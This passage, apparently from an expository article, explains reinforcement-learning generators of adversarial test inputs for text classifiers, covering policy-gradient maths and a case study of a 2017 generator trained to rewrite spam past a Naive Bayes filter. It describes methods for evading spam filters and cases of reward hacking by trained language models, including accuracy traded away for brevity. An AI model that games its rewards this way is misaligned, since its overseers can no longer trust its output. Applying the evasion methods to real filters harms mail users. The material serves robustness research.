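# Reinforcement-learning generators of test inputs for NLP models: reward design and failure modes

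## What a learned test generator does and how reinforcement learning trains it

A learned test generator is a language model that writes inputs on which another language-processing model, called the victim model, fails. The victim might sort film reviews, filter spam, translate or hold a conversation. Developers count the failures to estimate how robust the victim is, and they can add the inputs that caused them to its training data so that a later version fails less often.

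Worked examples for training a test generator are scarce because nobody knows in advance which inputs will break a particular victim model. But developers can run the victim on a generated text and score the text based on the output. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learns from such scores. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero et al., 2022) describes it in terms of a policy, which picks an action in each situation, and a reward, which measures how good the result is. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. For a test generator, the policy is the generator, the actions are the words it writes or the edits it makes to an existing text, and the reward depends on the victim's mistakes.

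### One film review, four goals

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a generator against a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One line they print is "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The correct label is negative. Suppose the classifier agrees and gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. (The probabilities, here and further down, are made up for the arithmetic.)

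An adversarial example is an altered input that the victim gets wrong although the correct answer has not changed. Roth and colleagues' paper also includes a paraphrase of the line, which begins by acknowledging the film's ambition and good intentions and ends "but it misses the entertainment bull's-eye". The paraphrase would be an adversarial example if the classifier labelled it positive, because a human reader would still take it for a bad review.

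The usual formal definition, as *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives it, asks for the nearest input that receives a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=l,\quad f(x')=l',\quad l \neq l'$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered version and $f$ the victim model. This works tolerably well for images, because a small enough change to the pixels is invisible and so leaves the picture's content unchanged. But it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and a tiny edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, changing "fails to hit" to "hit" makes a review favourable. A classifier that then answers "positive" is correct, so the test hasn't found an error.

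So designers of text generators usually want four things at once. The victim model has to fail on the rewrite. The rewrite has to be fluent, which rules out "safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye", another rewrite that Roth and colleagues saw during training. It has to keep the meaning of the original, which is called semantic preservation. It should also change little of the original text. Perturbation size measures this change in characters, words or edits. It is one word if "strike" replaces "hit", and much larger for the "misses" paraphrase.

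Many papers also check label invariance, which means that a human would still give the altered text its original label. This is a weaker requirement than semantic preservation. For example, "Safe conduct is badly acted" is still a negative review of the same film, but the complaint is different. The goals also conflict, because a larger change has more ways to flip the victim model's prediction and more ways to lose the original meaning. Roth and colleagues point out that there is no general consensus on which constraints an acceptable example must meet.

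Attacks also differ in how much access to the victim they need. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into four levels by what they use: the victim's gradients, which require access to its parameters; its output probabilities; only its final label; or nothing from the victim at all. Most of the generators discussed below need output probabilities, also called score access. Probabilities are useful because they show partial progress. If a rewrite lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.60, it has not fooled the classifier, but it has come closer, which a tester who saw only the label would not know.

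### Searching afresh or training once

Most attacks on text classifiers use search rather than learning. A program starts from the review, picks a word that matters to the classifier, swaps in a substitute and queries the victim. It keeps the swap if the probability of "negative" dropped, and repeats until the label flips or it reaches the query limit. With twelve words and ten substitutes for each, the review has $11^{12}$ possible versions, about three trillion, so the program has to choose which ones to try. Common choices are greedy search, which takes the best-looking swap at each step, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the better candidates. The program starts from scratch on each new review. Zang and colleagues criticize such methods for following fixed rules and having "no learning ability", and one search they cite needed more than 2,000 queries per example on average.

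A trained generator does most of that work during training. It rewrites many reviews, the victim scores the rewrites, and the generator's parameters are updated to make successful kinds of rewrites more likely. A new review then requires one run of the generator per candidate, plus the queries that check which candidates succeed. A generator can also restructure a whole sentence, while most search programs can only replace words one at a time.

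Training a generator may not work. Roth and colleagues describe it as potentially unstable and time-consuming, with output that can be ungrammatical, irrelevant or repetitive. A generator may also have learned the quirks of one victim model on one kind of text. To check for this, researchers can measure transfer, which is the generator's success on inputs, datasets or victim models not used in training.

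A method can use reinforcement learning without being a learned generator in this sense. The version of Zang and colleagues' method that uses output probabilities learns a new set of word-choice probabilities for each sentence it attacks, then discards them. It is therefore a search with a more sophisticated update rule.

### Where the gradient stops

Neural networks normally learn by gradients. Software works backwards from the final error through every step of the computation to find how a small change in each parameter would change that error. It would be convenient to train the generator this way by connecting it to the victim, holding the victim's parameters fixed, and adjusting the generator's parameters to raise the victim's error.

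Gradients cannot pass from the victim back to the generator because the generator samples its tokens. For each position in the sentence, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and draws one. The victim receives only the drawn token. If the probability of "misses" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw will nearly always be the same as before, and so will the victim's output. Occasionally the draw changes and the output jumps, so there is no gradient to follow. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives this as the reason for using policy gradients on language models: neither the sampling nor the reward is differentiable. In a test generator, the reward often includes counts of changed words and pass/fail checks, which have no useful gradient either.

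*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes a workaround that feeds the victim a weighted blend of all tokens instead of a single token, so gradients can pass through. The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random sampling, and a temperature setting controls how smooth the blend is. The victim has to accept blends as input, and the tester has to be able to differentiate through the victim. Neither is possible with score access alone.

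### Text as a series of actions

Policy gradient methods need only the score. They treat writing as a series of decisions. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, already had the set-up in this form: choosing the next word is an action, and the reward arrives when the sequence ends. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell it out for current language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each action appends a token, and every reward is zero until the token that ends the text. The probability of a whole rewrite $x'$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its steps,

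$$\pi_\theta(x' \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(x'_t \mid x, x'_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $x'_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(x,x')$ over the rewrites that the generator produces.

The oldest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, takes three steps to derive. For one fixed original $x$,

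$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{x'} R(x,x')\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)\, R(x,x')\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(x' \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,x')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) \big].$$

The reward of a given rewrite does not depend on the generator's parameters, so the gradient applies only to $\pi_\theta$. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta$ turns the sum into an average over the generator's own samples, and $\nabla\pi/\pi$ is the gradient of $\log\pi$. This average can be estimated from a few samples, whereas summing over all possible rewrites is infeasible. The estimate needs only the reward's numerical value, so the victim model can be behind a web interface. The lecture notes for Stanford CS229 explain that $\nabla\log\pi$ points in the direction that makes a sampled sequence more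 likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction.

One weakness of the formula is that the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the term for every token in the rewrite is multiplied by the same final reward. If "misses" fooled the classifier, "entertainment" gets equal credit for having been in the sentence. The estimates are therefore noisy unless averaged over many samples.

The standard remedy for the noise is a baseline $b$, an expected reward that training subtracts from the actual one. This looks as if it ought to distort the gradient. It doesn't, provided that $b$ does not depend on the rewrite drawn:

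$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) \big] = b \sum_{x'} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{x'} \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If $b$ depended on $x'$, we could not factor it out of the sum, and the argument would fail.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe one suitable $b$, a moving average of all rewards so far, which takes little compute. They prefer to draw several outputs for the same prompt and use the mean reward of the others as each output's baseline. Han and Hu show that including an output's own reward in the mean, which seems to break the independence condition, only shrinks the whole gradient by the factor $(G-1)/G$ for $G$ samples, which the learning rate absorbs.

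### One update in numbers

As a simple example, suppose a generator can produce only two rewrites of the review. It produces rewrite A, which swaps "hit" for "strike", with probability 0.8, and rewrite B, the "misses" paraphrase, with probability 0.2. The victim's probability for "negative" falls from 0.95 on the original to 0.90 on A and 0.40 on B. The reward is the size of the drop, which is 0.05 for A and 0.55 for B. B is an adversarial example, but the generator produces it only 20% of the time.

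Let the generator's only parameters be two scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$, which a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns into the two probabilities. The derivative of $\log \pi(B)$ with respect to $z_B$ is then $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and the derivative of $\log \pi(A)$ with respect to $z_B$ is $-0.2$. The expected reward is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.15$, which will serve as the baseline. A single draw changes $z_B$ by these amounts, times the learning rate:

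| Rewrite drawn | Chance | Reward | Change in $z_B$, no baseline | Change in $z_B$, baseline 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("strike") | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| B ("misses") | 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.44 | +0.32 |
| Average over draws | | 0.15 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The baseline leaves the average unchanged, as the proof requires, but cuts the variance from 0.0324 to 0.0144, less than half its original value. The reduction comes from the change in the row for A. Without a baseline, A's small positive reward makes A more likely, so four draws in five push the generator slightly the wrong way, and the occasional draw of B must offset them. With the baseline, A counts as worse than expected, so drawing either A or B pushes the generator towards B.

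Suppose the generator draws B and the learning rate is 1. Then $z_B$ rises by 0.32, $z_A$ falls by 0.32, and the probability of B goes from 0.20 to 0.32. A real generator uses the same parameters for every input, so this step also changes how it rewrites other reviews. This is how a trained generator can apply what it learned to a review it has never seen.

### Keeping the steps and the drift small

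The probability of B rose by more than half on the strength of one sample, which is a lot. REINFORCE in its basic form also uses each batch of samples once and discards it, because the formula calls for samples from the current policy. That is wasteful when each sample costs a query to the victim. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, takes several steps on the same batch and limits how far they can profitably go. It tracks the ratio $u = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between an action's probability now and its probability when the batch was drawn, and maximises the average of

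$$\min\big( u\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(u,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A} \big).$$

$\hat{A}$ is the advantage, roughly the reward minus the baseline, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Language-model training usually applies the formula to each token, but the two-rewrite example can treat a whole rewrite as one action. B's advantage is $0.55 - 0.15 = 0.40$, and its old probability is 0.20. Once its probability passes $1.2 \times 0.20 = 0.24$, the clipped term is smaller and no longer changes with $u$, so the sample of B stops contributing to the gradient.

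The minimum matters in the opposite case. If other samples in the batch had lowered B to 0.10, the unclipped term would be smaller, and its gradient would push B back up. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) states that a sample keeps its gradient exactly when $u$ lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ or has moved in the direction opposite to the one its advantage calls for. Clipping removes the incentive to move $u$ further, but one large step can still overshoot.

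How much clipping helps seems to depend on the model that training starts from. On seven simulated robot tasks, with small networks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Ahmadian and colleagues, who trained already capable language models on human preferences, found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference. They attribute this to pretrained models concentrating their probability on a few plausible next tokens, which makes extreme updates rare. The same probably applies to a generator that starts out as a decent paraphraser. A generator that starts from random parameters lacks this concentration. Ranzato and colleagues put the number of possible sentences of length $T$ at $W^T$, for a vocabulary of $W$ words (typically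 10,000 or more), so a random policy will rarely produce a good one.

PPO's clip compares the generator only with a recent version of itself, and a long run of small steps can still end anywhere. The KL penalty addresses this slower drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, charge the policy for moving away from $\rho$, the language model it started as:

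$$R_{\text{KL}}(x,x') = R(x,x') - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x' \mid x)}{\rho(x' \mid x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the example, B's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.32, so the log-ratio is 0.47. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.047, compared with a reward of 0.55.

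One of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments resembles test generation. A model wrote continuations of book passages and was rewarded according to the output of a classifier that judged whether reviews were positive. They write that optimising this reward without a constraint would lead to incoherent text. As they let the model drift further, the reward rose and the samples became less natural. They say that a penalty on this drift preserves some randomness in the output, keeps the policy in the region where the reward is still valid, and maintains coherence and relevance, which the reward does not measure. In a test generator, the penalty therefore partly serves the fluency goal.

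Shah and colleagues show that subtracting the log-ratio penalty from the reward, as above, gives an unbiased gradient. Putting the log-ratio directly into the loss and differentiating it there gives a gradient that averages to zero, for the same reason a baseline term does, so the penalty only adds noise.

The penalty also has a limit that follows from the algebra. For the policy that maximises $R_{\text{KL}}$, the odds between two rewrites are

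$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\rho(B)}{\rho(A)}\, \exp\!\left( \frac{R(B) - R(A)}{\beta} \right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, B ends up at 29%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 97% and A nearly disappears. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of just 0.05 would change the odds as much as the actual gap does at $\beta = 0.1$. Mode collapse is the narrowing of a generator's output to a few repeated patterns, and the definition in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds that this happens at the expense of equally valid alternatives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that even the penalised objective often has a collapsed policy as its target.

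### Two ways to combine the goals

So far the reward has been the drop in the victim's probability for the correct label, which covers the first goal only. Call that drop $F$. Let $L$ be a fluency score for the rewrite, $S$ a score for how similar its meaning is to the original's, and $D$ the perturbation size. Designers combine them in two general ways, a weighted sum and a constraint gate:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w_F F + w_L L + w_S S - w_D D$$

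$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} F & \text{if } L \ge \tau_L,\ S \ge \tau_S \text{ and } D \le \tau_D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the weights $w$ and the thresholds $\tau$, and can add a KL penalty to either form. For a rewrite with $F = 0.55$, $L = 0.9$, $S = 0.75$ and $D = 0.3$, the sum is 1.90 when every weight is 1. A gate with a similarity threshold of 0.8 gives the same rewrite a reward of 0, even if it passes the other two checks. If it does pass them, raising the similarity to 0.80 increases the sum to 1.95 and the gated reward to 0.55.

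In both forms, $L$ and $S$ come from other programs, usually language models, that stand in for a human reader because a newly generated sentence has no existing label to look up. This leaves room for reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as maximising the proxy, here the reward, while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The generator that Roth and colleagues trained sometimes padded the review with "and and and and and and" and sometimes added a phone number. They report that Wong's 2017 spam rewriter suffered from both reward hacking and a collapse in variety.

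## The first attempt and its collapse in 2017

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a generator to rewrite spam to get past a spam filter. This is the spam rewriter whose problems Roth and colleagues mention. Every training run collapsed before Wong could measure a success rate, but the paper includes the reward, the settings and sample outputs, which are enough to work out much of what went wrong.

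### A chatbot trainer aimed at a spam filter

Wong started from a method for training chatbots. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained two models. A generator wrote a reply to the last two lines of a dialogue, and a discriminator estimated the probability that a human had written it. The generator received that probability as its reward. The discriminator was updated five times for every generator update. Two networks trained against each other form a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that had worked well for images. Since gradients cannot pass through sampled text, Li and colleagues used REINFORCE with a baseline and called the combination adversarial REINFORCE.

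They also tried scoring unfinished replies to avoid giving every token in a reply the same reward. The generator completes each partial reply five times, and the average score of the completions becomes the reward for the partial reply's last token. For a 20-token reply, this takes 100 extra completions.

Training was unstable with either kind of reward. After a few hours the generator quickly got worse at predicting real dialogue, even if it had been pretrained. Li and colleagues' explanation is that after a few bad batches, the discriminator recognises everything the generator writes, so all the rewards are low. The generator can then learn that its replies are bad, but has almost no chance of sampling a good one. To counter this, they used teacher forcing, in which the generator also takes an ordinary supervised update on the human reply after each policy-gradient update. Human judges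 preferred the replies of the generator trained this way to those of an earlier system in 62% of single-reply comparisons, and preferred the earlier system's in 18%.

Wong kept the policy gradient but replaced the discriminator with the victim model, a spam filter. The reward was the probability the filter gave to the wrong label, "not spam". The filter stayed fixed because Wong wanted to find the weaknesses of that particular filter. Wong describes no teacher-forcing step, which would have been hard to add because it needs examples of good output, and there was no stock of spam already rewritten to pass this filter.

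### The filter, the judge and the reward

The victim was a Naive Bayes classifier, which Wong chose after asking specialists what real spam filters use. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. As Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write it out, the filter's verdict on a message with words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legit} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}.$$

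Each word has a fixed weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. This is a bag-of-words model, meaning it ignores word order. Wong trained the filter on about 27,000 messages from the Enron Spam dataset, roughly half of them spam, and it classified 96.0% of the validation messages correctly. To save computation, Wong cut or padded every message to 30 tokens and kept a vocabulary of 4,628 tokens, with a placeholder for all other words.

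To keep the rewrites close to the originals, Wong added a third model, the "impartial judge", which is an autoencoder, a recurrent network that compresses a message into a vector and then reconstructs the message from it. The reward uses the cosine similarity between the judge's vectors for the original and the rewrite, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Wong reasoned that a model never trained to separate spam from other mail should not share the filter's weaknesses. That seems sensible, but an autoencoder learns to reproduce wording, and Wong did not check its similarity scores against human judgements of meaning.

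The whole reward for a rewrite $x'$ of a message $x$ is

$$R(x,x') = w\,Q(x') + (1-w)\cos\big(J(x), J(x')\big),$$

where $Q$ is the filter's probability for "not spam", $J$ is the judge's vector and $w$ is the weight on misclassification. Wong tried $w$ = 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. This is a weighted-sum reward with terms for two of the usual four goals. It has no fluency score and no separate charge for perturbation size, and Wong adds no KL penalty.

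The generator had the same architecture as the judge and started with the judge's trained parameters, so it was initially a model for copying messages. Wong then trained it on 1,717 spam messages that neither the filter nor the judge had seen, in batches of ten, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. One pass through the messages, or epoch, was about 172 updates.

### What the generator wrote

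For a short while, the generator made useful changes. Wong observed that it had learned to replace or delete words that the filter associates with spam, such as "medication" and "unsubscribe". With $w = 0.5$, in a message beginning "dear customer! we have updated our programs list", it changed the words after the greeting to "we have have your version of programs", and the filter's non-spam score rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. In another message, it replaced "prize" with an exclamation mark, and the score rose from about 3 in a billion to about 190 in a billion.

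None of the quoted rewrites from this set moved a message across 0.5, the point at which the filter changes its verdict. The one that ends above 0.5, "enjoy internet control", came from a message that the filter had already scored at 0.99. One advertisement for life insurance started at $3.7 \times 10^{-17}$ and reached $4.8 \times 10^{-16}$. Under the filter's formula, the starting score corresponds to log-odds of about −38, which would have to rise to zero for the message to cross 0.5. Spread over 30 tokens, that is 1.26 per token, so every token would have to be replaced by one that favours legitimate mail about three and a half times as strongly, and the result would probably no longer advertise life insurance.

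The runs then collapsed at every setting of $w$ within one to four epochs, or about 170 to 690 updates. A preliminary search over learning rates and other settings did not prevent the collapse. Wong sorts the bad output into three kinds.

Some rewrites drifted in meaning, especially with more weight on misclassification. A lottery message that began "winning notifications ! ! ! easy way lottery agency number" came out as "winning winning ! ! ! our teens health health promotions". A human would probably still call this spam, so the rewrite may well pass as label-invariant, but it fails on semantic preservation because it no longer mentions the lottery.

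As training went on, the generator also learned to exploit the filter's arithmetic by writing strings of words that the filter strongly associates with legitimate mail, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". Wong calls the result "Enronese" and classes it as reward hacking. The dataset made this easy. According to *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, the legitimate messages came from particular Enron users, so the company's office and energy-trading vocabulary is a nearly sure sign of legitimate mail. It isn't clear that the filter is wrong about these strings, since they no longer advertise anything.

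Spammers had been using the same trick for years, without any learning. In 2005 Lowd and Meek measured how many legitimate-looking words a spammer has to append to a message to get it past a filter. If the spammer could send test messages to the filter first, appending 30 words got half of the blocked spam through. The appended words leave the sales pitch intact. Wong's generator, however, had only 30 tokens for the whole message, so any word it added to fool the filter had to replace part of the original.

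In the last stage, the subject line became repetitive, with "! ! ! !" followed by a long row of closing brackets. Wong reports similar output from all the runs.

Wong then tried an easier task, selecting from the 1,717 messages the 171 that the filter was least sure were spam, in the hope that the generator would find useful rewards more often. The rewrites improved somewhat, in Wong's subjective judgement, and one, from a run with $w = 0.95$, crossed the threshold. The original was a begging letter from the son of a late president, and the rewrite raised the filter's non-spam score from 0.008 to 0.984. But the rewrite contains "am kind of of president - president president ceo", so it is hard to count as the same letter. A milder rewrite at $w = 0.5$ changed "i just found a site" to "i have found a site" and raised the score from 0.08 to 0.13. After several epochs these runs collapsed as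 well. Wong still thought the idea promising and suggested starting on easy messages and moving to harder ones in stages.

### How a sum lets one goal buy off another

The "dear customer" message can show what the reward encouraged. Given this message, the generator might output a plain copy, a faithful rewrite, or a string of nonsensical Enronese. Wong reports the non-spam scores for the copy and the rewrite. The similarities and the Enronese's score of 0.99 are illustrative.

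| Output | Non-spam score | Similarity | Reward, $w = 0.5$ | Reward, $w = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.00008 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.476 | 0.049 |
| Nonsense | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.645 | 0.956 |

With equal weights, the faithful rewrite gets a lower reward than a copy, because it gains 0.001 for moving the filter and loses 0.025 for the change in wording. The generator starts out copying, so the baseline will settle near 0.50. Against that baseline, the faithful rewrite has an advantage of −0.024 and the nonsense has an advantage of +0.145. Training therefore makes the nonsense more likely and the faithful rewrite less likely, even though the faithful rewrite is partial progress.

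In log-odds, the scale on which a Naive Bayes filter adds up its evidence, the rewrite had moved the score about a third of the way from its original value to 0.5. But the reward uses the probability, which hardly changes while the filter is still confident. This matters less on the 171 easier messages, where the rise from 0.08 to 0.13 adds 0.025 to the reward at equal weights, enough to offset the loss when similarity falls to 0.95.

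No choice of weight fixes this for these three outputs. The faithful rewrite beats the copy only if $w$ is above 0.963, and it beats the nonsense only if $w$ is below 0.397. This is a known limitation of weighted sums. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the policies that no other policy matches or beats on every goal from the smaller set that can score best under some choice of weights. The faithful rewrite belongs only to the larger set. A generator that copies 998 messages in a thousand and writes nonsense for the other two would have about the same average non-spam score as the faithful rewriter, but an average similarity of 0.9986 instead of 0.95, so it would score higher under any weighted sum.

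The sum does not always favour the wrong output. At equal weights, a rewrite with similarity 0.95 would beat the nonsense once its non-spam score passed 0.34, so a real adversarial example could earn the highest reward of all. The trouble is in getting there. Until the score reaches about 0.05, such a rewrite earns less than a copy, and the generator has to cross that stretch by luck while the nonsense pays at once. At $w = 0.95$ even the destination is doubtful, because the rewrite would need a score above 0.95 to win. (A constraint gate with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would put the faithful rewrite first, though only by 0.002.)

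### The reward, the training and the small model

The arithmetic explains the Enronese well, and Wong gives the same explanation, that the filter's high confidence outweighed the penalty for dissimilarity. The arithmetic explains the rows of brackets less well, since they presumably get little reward for similarity and Wong describes them as a low-reward region. If their reward was low, the brackets are a failure of training, and a better reward might not have prevented them.

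Wong blames the instability of GAN-style training, but that can explain the collapse only in part. In a GAN, the discriminator improves faster than the generator can keep up, and Li and colleagues describe this as the start of their breakdowns. Wong's filter never improved. In both set-ups, though, the generator receives low rewards and has no examples of anything better. *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text* (2018) describes a related stall, in which rewards near zero almost stop the updates, and reports that teacher forcing eased mode collapse in a similar generator. *Neural Text Generation* (2018) attributes the problem to REINFORCE itself, which keeps raising the probability of particular tokens that score well. That would be consistent with the exclamation marks. Replacing "prize" with an exclamation mark had raised the filter's score, and the generator may have kept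 adding more for that reason. Wong ran no experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

The 2017 generator was also a small recurrent network, trained on 30-token fragments of email, but recent work on much larger models suggests that a better model would have failed with the same reward too. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, adding a second reward for something easy, such as a short answer. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a model trained for correctness alone found it in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity gave the wrong answer in eight. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of problems within four tries when trained on the sum, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only for correct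 answers.

Li, Woo and colleagues also prove a result that explains the pattern. In the simplest case, one kind of answer always earns the easy reward, another earns the hard reward with probability $\rho$, and no answer earns both. If each reward is worth 1, the easy kind earns 1 on average and the hard kind earns $\rho$. In idealised training without sampling noise, the model converges to the easy kind whenever $\rho$ is below 1, even if it starts out favouring the hard kind. In their experiments, lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

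Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length when training on mathematics problems. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns 2 out of 3, which is close to the 1.973 reached. Their Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it, but a weaker DeepSeek model's rose from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same kind of summed reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training work, says that the summed reward describes a good agent but does not require the model to be one.

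These experiments involved solving problems rather than attacking a classifier, so they don't prove that a modern generator would have failed on Wong's task. But they make it hard to attribute the trade-off between goals to the size of Wong's model.

The small model probably does explain the poor quality of the rewrites. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase spam less aggressively, without using reinforcement learning, and sent the result through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter with a Bayesian classifier. Of 137 rewritten messages with most of their headers removed, 101 (73.7%) got through. The average similarity to the originals was about 0.8. Replacing spam-like words from a prepared list got none of the comparable messages through, so rephrasing whole sentences seems to have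 mattered.

SpamAssassin is a different victim from Wong's, and in some ways a weaker one. Without the headers, it missed 91% of the spam even before rephrasing, and with the original headers, the rephrased messages got through only 9.4% of the time. Still, a language model that can paraphrase starts with roughly the ability that Wong's generator was trying to learn. Wong's network could copy a message but had never learned to paraphrase one, and it had a few hundred updates in which to learn.

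Wong's choice of filter also shaped the result. A bag-of-words filter ignores word order, so a jumble of words typical of legitimate email scores as well as a coherent message. Wong suspected that the filter was too simple to be fooled by subtle changes in meaning. A victim model that takes context into account might have resisted the nonsense made of Enron words, but the generator could still have found another kind, as the repeated "and" and the phone numbers in Roth and colleagues' film reviews suggest.

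## Pretraining, a penalty on edits and the causes of slow learning, 2019 to 2021

In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained their generator to paraphrase and misspell before starting reinforcement learning, which Wong had not done. They also rewarded it for leaving most of the text unchanged. Their Adversarial Examples Generator (AEG) cut the accuracy of a film-review classifier from 89.95% to 18.5%.

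### A generator that can already misspell

A generator that picks whole words from a fixed vocabulary has trouble producing misspellings, because no vocabulary contains all of them. Vijayaraghavan and Roy therefore built the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output, with two levels. A word-level recurrent network predicts the next word, and a character-level network spells it out, with or without errors. In their example, "movie was good" becomes "film is gud". For "gud", the word-level network outputs a placeholder for an unknown word, and the character-level network generates the spelling.

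The encoder, which reads the original text, also learns to predict the victim's output from a weighted summary of the words. The victim probably relies on the words with large weights. The decoder receives this summary at every step as a hint about whether to alter the current word. This requires only score access.

For pretraining, Vijayaraghavan and Roy randomly sampled 5 million pairs from three paraphrase collections. They then inserted, deleted or replaced characters in up to 10% of the words, and added some pairs that differed only in spelling. The generator learned by teacher forcing to produce the second text of each pair from the first, and its loss was the sum of the word-level and character-level errors. This stage does not use the victim classifier. It makes plausible edits likely, and reinforcement learning is then needed to find which of those edits fool the classifier.

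### The greedy output as baseline

For the second stage they used self-critical sequence training, a form of REINFORCE that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, devised for models that describe pictures. The model writes two outputs for each input. One is a random sample $x^s$, and the other is the greedy output $\hat{x}$, which takes the most probable token at every step. The greedy output's reward is the baseline:

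$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big( R(x,x^s) - R(x,\hat{x}) \big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x^s \mid x).$$

Training makes a sample more likely if it scores higher than the greedy output and less likely if it scores lower. The greedy output does not depend on which sample the model drew, so using its score as the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. This also avoids training a separate network to estimate the expected reward. The method requires one extra output per input, which for a test generator means one extra query to the victim. Rennie and colleagues used it to raise the best score on a public captioning leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions.

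In the earlier example with two rewrites, the greedy output is A, so the baseline is A's reward of 0.05. Drawing A now changes nothing. Drawing B, which happens 20% of the time, raises $z_B$ by $0.50 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The average change is still 0.08, and the variance is 0.0256, compared with 0.0324 with no baseline and 0.0144 with the mean reward as the baseline. The greedy output is therefore a convenient baseline but not always a very good one. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) changes the baseline to reduce the variance and keeps the rest of the method.

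There seems to be a mistake in Vijayaraghavan and Roy's version of the formula. Their equation 7 gives the loss as

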